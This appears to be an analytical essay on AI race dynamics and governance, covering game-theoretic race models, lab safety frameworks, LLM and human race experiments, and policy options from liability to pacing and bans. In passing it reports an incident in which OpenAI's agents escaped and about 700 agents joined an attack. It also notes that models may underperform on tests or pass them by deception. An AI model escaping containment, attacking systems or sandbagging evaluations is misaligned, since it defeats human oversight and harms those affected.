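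Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to launch. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a firm and losing is worth 0. Whoever launches first creates a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each firm 100. A firm that launches expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. If it waits and its rival launches, it expects −20. The firm is better off by 8 if it launches, even though it expects a loss. If the disaster costs 1,000, the figures are −192 and −200, and launching is still better by 8. Tan calls the conditions under which firms launch at an expected loss the "suicide region". The region grows with the size of the disaster, because a worse disaster lowers the expected value of launching but doesn't change either firm's decision to launch.

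The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption that the rival will launch. If both firms hold back in this example, each gets 0, which is better than −12, so neither has a reason to launch. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that such cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, a rival will accelerate by default. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models are already racing, and they can still hold back because each can see and respond to what the other does. The cancellation depends on a firm believing that its restraint won't influence its rival, and that belief can be false even when a race is well advanced.

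Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because they would leave the prize intact. To eliminate the suicide region, he would hold developers liable for the damage or give the loser part of the prize.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium. In the model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. A simplified version shows how self-interest can favour the moratorium. Suppose the states are evenly matched, and a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is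 therefore better if C is above about 2.3.

So a government doesn't need to value survival near-infinitely to prefer a mutual pause. But if the other state races, a state that pauses faces the same 15% danger with no chance of victory. As in Tan's cancellation, racing is then the better reply however large C is. Uncertainty about who would win weakens the cancellation, because a state that pauses might still come first, and would then do so safely. In the full model, a high enough C can therefore make each state pause whatever the other does.

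Roussel and colleagues also describe a lopsided case where the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state gambles on overtaking it. They argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, including a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence of public worry doesn't show how governments weigh the danger against losing to a rival.

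### Whether openness makes the race safer

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that teams usually take more risk when they know how capable their rivals are. In most of the newer models, information slows the race. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information and different opportunities to use it.

| Model | What rivals learn | What they can do about it | Effect on the race |
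|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Choose a safety level once | Usually more dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | How fast each firm is developing | Change speed at any time | Easier to sustain pacing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Whether a rival has stopped | Stop too, or keep going | Usually shorter, but mixed when trust is limited |
| Gan | The research findings themselves | Use them immediately | As slow as under a common rule |

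Teams in the Oxford model can't reward a rival for being careful or punish it for being reckless, so information about rivals mostly increases the temptation to be reckless. When firms can keep adjusting their behavior, each can use similar information to show restraint only if the other does.

Even then, more transparency can backfire. In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster, and if it is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first and is tempted to wait. Once detection is fast enough, that equilibrium returns.

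Gan's result concerns a much more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research adds to the danger of a frontier that all of them share, so both reasons for excessive speed disappear. Gan admits that real publication falls short of this, because labs release findings late, keep some private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading them. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out people who would use published methods to do harm.

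The case for openness is therefore much stronger for the speed of research than for its results. An outside evaluator with access to a lab's internal work could report whether the lab was accelerating without revealing how its AI models worked. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an example. Current disclosure is close to the reverse of what the theoretical models support, because public rankings show the leading labs how small their leads are, while the labs' internal speed stays mostly hidden.

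### How people and language models play the race

The laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also offers some evidence on whether people make their caution conditional in this way. The experimenters recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, but a winner who had made them could lose everything. The maximum probability of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

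With a maximum of 60%, two players who always chose the unsafe option would expect about 27 units each, while two who always played safe would expect 59. The players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90%.

The experimenters had registered two predictions in advance, one about the level of risk and one about people's attitude to it, and both failed. People behaved no differently at 60% risk than at 90%. The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. Most clearly, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. People were also more likely to switch to safe play after the opponent made a safe choice.

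The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Being ahead reduced unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but that estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The study gives stronger evidence that people match their rivals' choices than that fear of falling behind drives them. Because each player's risk was private, the study can't test Tan's argument.

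In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared 60 sequences of play from each with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. Strategies varied far more among people than across the sequences from most of the models. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but some Gemini models responded more to the level of risk.

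In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently make the models more reckless. The effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. When the prompt did not describe a character, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place than in the lead. When the prompt described a company executive with a high tolerance for risk, it took more risks in the lead than in last place.

These results are weak evidence of how AI would behave if it ran a lab's research. Pham and colleagues first tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, and relabeling the two choices sometimes changed how it played. They did not run the full test on the other seven models, so some of the differences between those models may reflect confusion rather than strategy.

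### What companies say they will do if rivals are less careful

Several frontier labs have published safety frameworks that make their caution partly conditional on what competitors do. These frameworks set out which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 similarly states that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

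Anthropic's clause has grown broader over time. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 the company separated the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that stopping would not help if less careful developers pressed ahead.

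These clauses resemble the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm holds back until it sees its rival stop doing so. The threat of that response deters the rival because the rival would lose by triggering it. But a lab that never meant to be careful loses little when others relax their safeguards, and with half a dozen developers, a single careless one could release the others from their promises. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

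In Gan's main scenario, a single lab that slows down lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, so the argument that slowing down alone achieves nothing is also too strong. Everyone else benefits greatly, even though the lab itself loses more than it gains.

### The case that the race is overstated

*Against Racing to AGI* argues that states do not have to race and that racing is in nobody's interest, because international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk. It opposes the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival depends on getting it first.

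Another essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom and see how the game changes. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. The models above suggest that this holds only if the danger is small compared with the prize. When the danger is larger, a developer does best to race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. Mistrust is then the obstacle, and two sides that would both rather stop can still race each other to disaster. Reassurance and monitoring might be enough to prevent this, whereas a true prisoner's dilemma would require a penalty or a reward.

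Labs might move fast even if they weren't competing. In Gan's model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, each lab spends at least half its computing power on research even with no prize to compete for, just because it is impatient and ignores the harm it could cause other labs. A chief executive who privately thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% may want the product soon and may blame competition because it is a convenient excuse.

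Hassabis and Amodei have said that they would prefer to slow down together, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to do so, but such declarations are easy to make. Accepting outside monitoring of internal research would be more convincing, because it would be a small burden for a company that intended to slow down whenever its rivals did and a much larger one for a company that intended to keep going.

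## What governments and companies can do to steer

Naudé and Dimitri suggested four policies that stop short of a ban: a second prize, public procurement, a tax that rises with how unfriendly an AGI is, and patent reform. These change developers' incentives without restricting what they may build. Liability, laws for the most capable models, limits on development speed, and outright prohibition go progressively further. As of early December 2026, binding rules mostly require developers to assess their models, publish their plans, and report accidents. Limits on speed exist only as pledges by individual companies and as proposals.

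### Prizes and public procurement

In the Oxford model with five teams and an enmity of 0.5, paying each losing team a fifth of what AGI is worth to the winner cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 33%. But paying all four losers would take 80% of that value. If AGI is worth trillions of dollars, no government could credibly promise that much.

The winner could pay instead. If 20% of its gains went to the four losers in equal shares, the same model gives a 36% chance of disaster, at no cost to the public. Developers have a reason to sign such a contract now, while none of them knows who will win. They would have to agree on who counts as a loser, or new companies might enter the race just to collect a share. Enforcing the contract would be harder, because a company that controls a world-dominating technology could refuse to pay.

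Public procurement is easier to start. A government can promise to buy AI that meets a safety specification, which gives a careful developer a customer it might otherwise lose to a faster rival. The US government already buys a lot of frontier AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Department of War reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. Dividing the business among eight suppliers is a little like offering a second prize, since a company can lose the race and still keep its contract. But the stated purpose of the agreements was military superiority, and a buyer that wants the most capable system as soon as possible makes the race worse.

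OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would make safety requirements a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate, like the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations, depends on prerequisites the blueprint never states. An agency can't reject an unsafe model until someone has decided which tests count and who is competent to run them. The gate would also have little influence over a company that earns nearly all its money from private customers.

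### A tax on unfriendliness

Naudé and Dimitri's tax would take more from the winner the less friendly its AGI turned out to be. But the tax would be due only after the AGI was built. If an unfriendly AGI had killed everyone or taken control, nobody could collect the tax, and a developer who foresaw this would ignore it. In the Oxford model, every team's payoff after a disaster is zero, so there would be nothing to tax.

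A government could instead tax skipped precautions in advance. Suppose it can observe each team's safety level, s, and taxes the winner's gains at a rate of 50% × (1 − s). A winner that took no precautions would pay half its gains, and a completely safe one would pay nothing. With five teams, no information about capabilities, μ at 1 and an enmity of 0.5, each team then chooses a safety level of about 0.69, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 31%. The winner pays about 15.5% of its gains. A flat tax at that rate would lower the chance of disaster only to 51%, so most of the benefit comes from taxing safer teams less. If enmity is 1, however, the sliding tax lowers the chance only from 80% to 76%.

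The sliding tax assumes that the tax office can measure s. In practice an inspector would see test results, staff numbers and written procedures, and companies would buy the precautions that lowered their tax at the least expense. A system that only appears friendly, one of the dangers the tax is meant to address, would pass the inspection, and its developer would pay the lowest rate. A tax on computing power would be much easier to assess, but it would fall equally on careful and careless developers. The sliding tax therefore depends on the same competent, independent auditors as the procurement gate, and on a common rate among countries.

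### Patents

A patent gives an inventor a monopoly, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how the invention works. Naudé and Dimitri singled out patents on inventions made by AI. A company whose AGI could invent faster than anyone else might use these patents to keep rivals out of whole industries, so refusing to grant them would reduce the reward for building AGI first.

American law already does part of this. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor. But a company can name an employee who worked with the AI, and a patent office has no good way to check how much that employee contributed. Frontier labs also protect their training methods largely through secrecy, and weaker patents would give them another reason to do so. Of the four policies, this one seems least likely to make an AGI race safer, although it might spread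 the race's gains more widely.

### Putting protective technology first

Governments can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom named this differential technological development in 2002.

Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus arrives three years before a cheap way to detect and block such viruses, and the chance of disaster is 2% in each of those years. The total risk is about 6%. Developing the defence a year sooner or the AI a year later would lower it to about 4%. But delaying the AI also postpones any benefits from it, which makes faster defence more attractive to people who want those benefits soon.

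Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend measures of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress. They propose work on resilience and on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other, and they rule out policies that would put more cautious labs at a disadvantage. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. In case slowing becomes necessary, they propose setting thresholds for dangerous automation in advance, then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster.

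Somebody has to decide which research is protective, and research that protects people often adds to the danger too. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether they want to fix the flaws or exploit them. Research that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to businesses, which brings in money for the next, more capable model. The clearest candidates for protective research are outside AI, such as better air filtration or screening of DNA orders. These protect people against a virus made by a terrorist or a rogue AI, but they do nothing about an AI that hides its goals.

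### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, so it considers costs it would otherwise ignore. This works well for ordinary accidents, without a regulator. An injured party only has to show that the harm occurred, that the product caused it and, under a fault standard, that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Amodei supports a fault standard. He argues, in passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, that new AI laws shouldn't weaken existing liability and that obeying them shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Others in industry and government have wanted less liability. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports Google's position in March 2025 that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, reproduced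 in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations to ensure that they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less as the possible disaster grows. At $10 million per death, a company worth $1 trillion could pay damages for 100,000 deaths. Any deaths beyond that would cost its shareholders nothing more, because the company would already be bankrupt.

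The legal scholar Gabriel Weil offers a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. Suppose a developer's carelessness caused $10 million of damage and carried a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion. The expected damage from that risk is $1 billion, so the developer would owe about $1.01 billion. A company could pay that, and would have to do so before any catastrophe happened. Weil's proposal would fit cases like the attack on Hugging Face. But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and expert estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

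### Laws for the most capable models

Three laws already treat the most general models more strictly than the rest, as Naudé and Dimitri recommended. To decide when the stricter rules apply, the laws start from the amount of computation a developer used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, rather than from the arrival of AGI.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
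|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | General-purpose models, presumed to qualify above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Binding since August 2025, with fines available from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Binding since January 2026 |
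| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

The European law is the strongest of the three. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, a 3% fine is $900 million, enough to affect a launch decision. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The American state laws rely on publicity and modest fines, and neither requires a regulator's approval before release.

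However, Europe's law largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The July incident fell into this gap because OpenAI never intended to release its main prototype. California's law covers more of what happens inside the laboratory, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws call the recent behaviour of AI agents a warning shot.

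A company can obey a disclosure law without changing much. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He expects that any developer could meet a requirement to write risk reports while defeating its purpose, unless someone with power over the company judges the reports.

The US government has been less consistent. President Biden's 2023 executive order, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, required companies to disclose large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The government has kept the framework confidential. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked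 the president to publish it. Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewed model met a demanding standard.

### What should trigger a rule

Computing power is a convenient trigger for oversight because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against chips and electricity. Governments can use it to decide whom to watch, but 10²⁶ operations is no longer an unusual amount for a frontier lab. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed that many in under two days if they ran at 40% of their peak speed.

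The link between computing power and danger also weakens over time. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed threshold will then miss dangerous models, but lowering it will cover many harmless ones. The count also doesn't include how many copies of a model a company runs together, and about 700 agents joined the attack in July.

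A capability threshold is tied more directly to what people worry about. A law might require stronger safeguards once a model can plan a cyberattack without help or do most of the work of an AI researcher. But evaluators can measure a model's capabilities only once it is at least partly trained, and it may do worse on a test than it could. The two triggers work better together. Regulators can use computing power to choose which models need testing, then use the test results to determine what the developer must do next.

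### The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

Tests and audits affect speed only if somebody can make a developer wait. In July, employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked for a way to do this in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped (Nolan, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

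MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the employees urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, and somebody who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can still want governments to have that ability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused training after the incident and then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself.

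Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. In the first step, every frontier company would give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models, report incidents and verify that the company kept its promises. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

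Step two is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would prevent such agreements. In step three, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei mentions a speed limit on AI that improves itself, comparable to the SALT treaties that capped nuclear missiles, which he thinks is just barely possible. Meanwhile, he would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He also wants companies to start setting standards now, since legislation takes time.

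Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting people watch, and Infobae fairly objects that this is different from slowing down. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain a slower pace only if each sees quickly when another speeds up, so monitoring has to come first.

Anthropic began working with METR in October, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Zvi reports that both labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can't tell whether a company is racing unless they can see how it trains its next model.

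### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company agreed to control and monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside assessor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. IANS adds that the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.

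Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that the document containing these pledges has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether the pledges could later become law. Support for outside assessors was still a change for the administration, whose officials had distrusted many such assessors because of their ties to effective altruism.

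The Accord relies mainly on the threat of embarrassment before the board. Directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know, which could matter in court. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, the reports go to its own directors, and no outsider can stop a training run. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so in Gan's model they would race as before.

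The Center for AI Safety thinks that the commitments add little to what the leading companies had already promised, and that an agreement to meet regularly about standards may matter more. Companies could use those meetings to negotiate common limits, if competition law allows it.

The companies have since set dates for their pledges. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Observers will soon be able to see which companies have done these things, but will need other evidence to judge whether the controls work.

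### A speed limit on self-improvement

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the proposal, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes it, companies would assess a new model when they began to train it or use it internally, instead of waiting for its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. These rules would go well beyond the American state laws.

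The speed limit is the most original part. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The limit is meant to prevent a chain in which each new model is immediately used to develop the next.

How much time this adds depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the old model makes research a times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it b times as fast. During a wait of w days, the lab continues at the old speed, so it loses about

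w × (1 − a/b)

days of progress. If a is 1.6 and b is 2, a 90-day wait costs 18 days. If b is 10, it costs about 76. The limit is therefore mild while AI is a moderately useful assistant and severe when each generation is a great leap, which is when people have most reason to want more time. It can't slow a lab below the speed it had already reached with its old model, however.

Enforcement would be difficult because safety research and capability research use many of the same programs, experiments and people. A developer could have the new model build better testing software during the wait, then use that software to train its successor the day the wait ended. Inspectors would need to see the instructions staff give the model and its output, which again requires evaluators inside the company.

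For the fifth principle, Amodei would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds until their safeguards had improved to match. He rejects the alternative of capping computing power, and would leave an agency such as CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to set the thresholds. He doesn't suggest any himself, so nobody can say how much the rule would slow companies down.

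Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a 14-day wait, which loses less than three days of progress on the first set of figures above. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. So Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, which it had not promised in September. But Diario TI notes that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company can end them at any time.

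### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, and requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Amodei's waiting period restricts the rate of progress, while OpenAI would also restrict the level of capability, on the grounds that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it was perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

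OpenAI's preferred metric is perplexity, which it uses alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training with little computation, and it changes smoothly, whereas the score on a difficult test may stay near zero and then rise suddenly.

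Perplexity figures from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same text and count words in the same way. The text must also be new to the models, since a model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly. More fundamentally, a model can become much more capable without predicting text any better, for example through training on long tasks, better tools or running many copies together. If regulators relied on perplexity alone, developers would put their effort into those methods.

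For the first threshold, OpenAI would require developers to show that people can still monitor the model. This is a sensible start, because most other safeguards are useless if nobody can see what an AI is doing. But the requirement would still need a passing standard and an independent examiner, and OpenAI specifies neither.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, despite the real competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other labs held themselves to a comparable standard. Publishing its perplexity over time, as it has promised, would be a useful first disclosure because it would show rivals something about how quickly OpenAI is moving. The rest of the proposal depends on other companies or governments agreeing to it.

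### Prohibition

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a high enough tax has the same effect as a ban, because at 80% even the leading team gives up. They nevertheless considered an outright ban infeasible. A ban would have been hard to enforce in 2019 because work towards AGI used the same computers, methods and people as useful narrow AI, so an inspector could hardly have told the two apart. Any country that doubted the others' compliance would also have had a reason to continue in secret.

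The first obstacle is smaller now. Each of the leading American developers uses the equivalent of at least several hundred thousand advanced chips in large data centres with enormous power supplies, and very few factories can make such chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on this concentration of hardware. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips, prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the European threshold), and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing and that better training methods could undermine the limits.

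The strongest case for such a ban starts from a premise OpenAI accepts, that an AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control. If so, a mistake with superintelligence may be impossible to correct. Pacing requires regulators to recognise the last safe step in advance, using tests that a capable system might pass by deception and thresholds that companies will press them to relax. A ban set well below the dangerous level of capability doesn't require regulators to identify that step. Provided it binds every country able to build superintelligence, nobody would have to fear a rival building it first. People would also keep many of the benefits of AI, because present systems could still help with medicine and science.

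The draft treaty's weak points are its computation limit and the length of the ban. If training keeps getting cheaper, inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller projects, and inspections that start with a few dozen data centres may eventually extend to ordinary offices. The limit is also far below the computation used to train today's best models, so it would stop many harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

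The length of a ban matters because the prudential case counts the lives of people who would die waiting for better medicine. On Bostrom's figures, if the only choice is between launching superintelligence and never launching it, a launch that would add 20 years to the average life is worth a risk of up to 33%. Almost every forecast of the risk is lower. A permanent ban is therefore hard to justify by the interests of the living, unless they value other things enough to outweigh the extra years or today's AI could deliver most of the medical gains. A ban that ends when developers can show that superintelligence is safe is much easier to defend. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for such a ban, to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

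The stricter measure is the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Casar argues that Congress must outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. The bill remains a proposal, and an American law would not by itself stop development in other countries.

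Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour one that included everybody. If Amodei would still oppose it, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is about whether careful work can make superintelligence safe, and no treaty or inspection system would settle that.

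Support for an international agreement has also grown outside the industry. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 60 well-known online creators launched a campaign called Team Human on 3 October to demand an agreement to slow AI down. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman repeated at the UN Security Council in September that humans must stay in control. In a post that month he had warned that AI might take control away from people, which is close to the control problem, or that one person or company might gain too much power through it, which is close to the political problem. But he was not asking for a ban, and OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. Washington and Beijing have begun something much more modest. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

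## Whether steering would work or backfire

The case for steering fails if nobody can steer AI, or if trying to makes a catastrophe more likely. Some critics think technology will develop the same way whatever governments decide. Others expect a careful country to lose to a careless one, or large companies to use the rules to their own advantage. A few philosophers argue that safety work can backfire by delaying a small accident until it becomes a large one.

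### Can societies steer a technology at all?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops according to its own logic, and that societies adapt to it far more than they choose it. Its best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that people had made independently at about the same time, including calculus and the telephone. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones. *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, a 2025 essay by the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or leave others to start it.

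The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that even if people choose freely, a society that rejects a powerful technology risks losing wars and markets to one that adopts it. Over a long enough period, mostly adopters would remain.

That may be right over centuries, but the prudential case is about decades. It requires that people can change when a technology arrives, in what order and with what safeguards, even if somebody would eventually build it. A ten-year delay, though short in the history of technology, is a quarter of the 40 years that Bostrom gives the average person.

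Dafoe's mechanism also suggests that restraint should fail when a technology gives its owner a large advantage and nobody can see whether rivals are holding back. Past attempts at restraint fit this pattern fairly well.

| Technology | What governments restrained | How they checked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals (Montreal Protocol, 1987) | Production and use | National reports on production and trade, with independent measurements of the air | Emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, rose again after 2012, partly from eastern China |
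| Human reproductive cloning (national bans, mostly since 1997) | Creating cloned babies | Licences for clinics, conditions on funding, scientists' reputations | No binding worldwide treaty, and no federal ban in the United States |
| Nuclear weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968) | Spread to more countries | International inspectors who account for nuclear material | Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 |
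| Biological weapons (Biological Weapons Convention, 1972) | Development, production and stockpiling | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme after joining |

The ozone treaty worked best. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Cheating could also be detected in the air, but scientists did not report the new CFC-11 emissions until 2018. China then cracked down, and global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

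Nobody has produced a verified human clone, although scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018. Enforcement is only part of the reason, because hardly anyone wants a clone and people who want children have other options. A related taboo did not stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced that same year the birth of babies whose embryos he had genetically edited. A Chinese court jailed him for three years.

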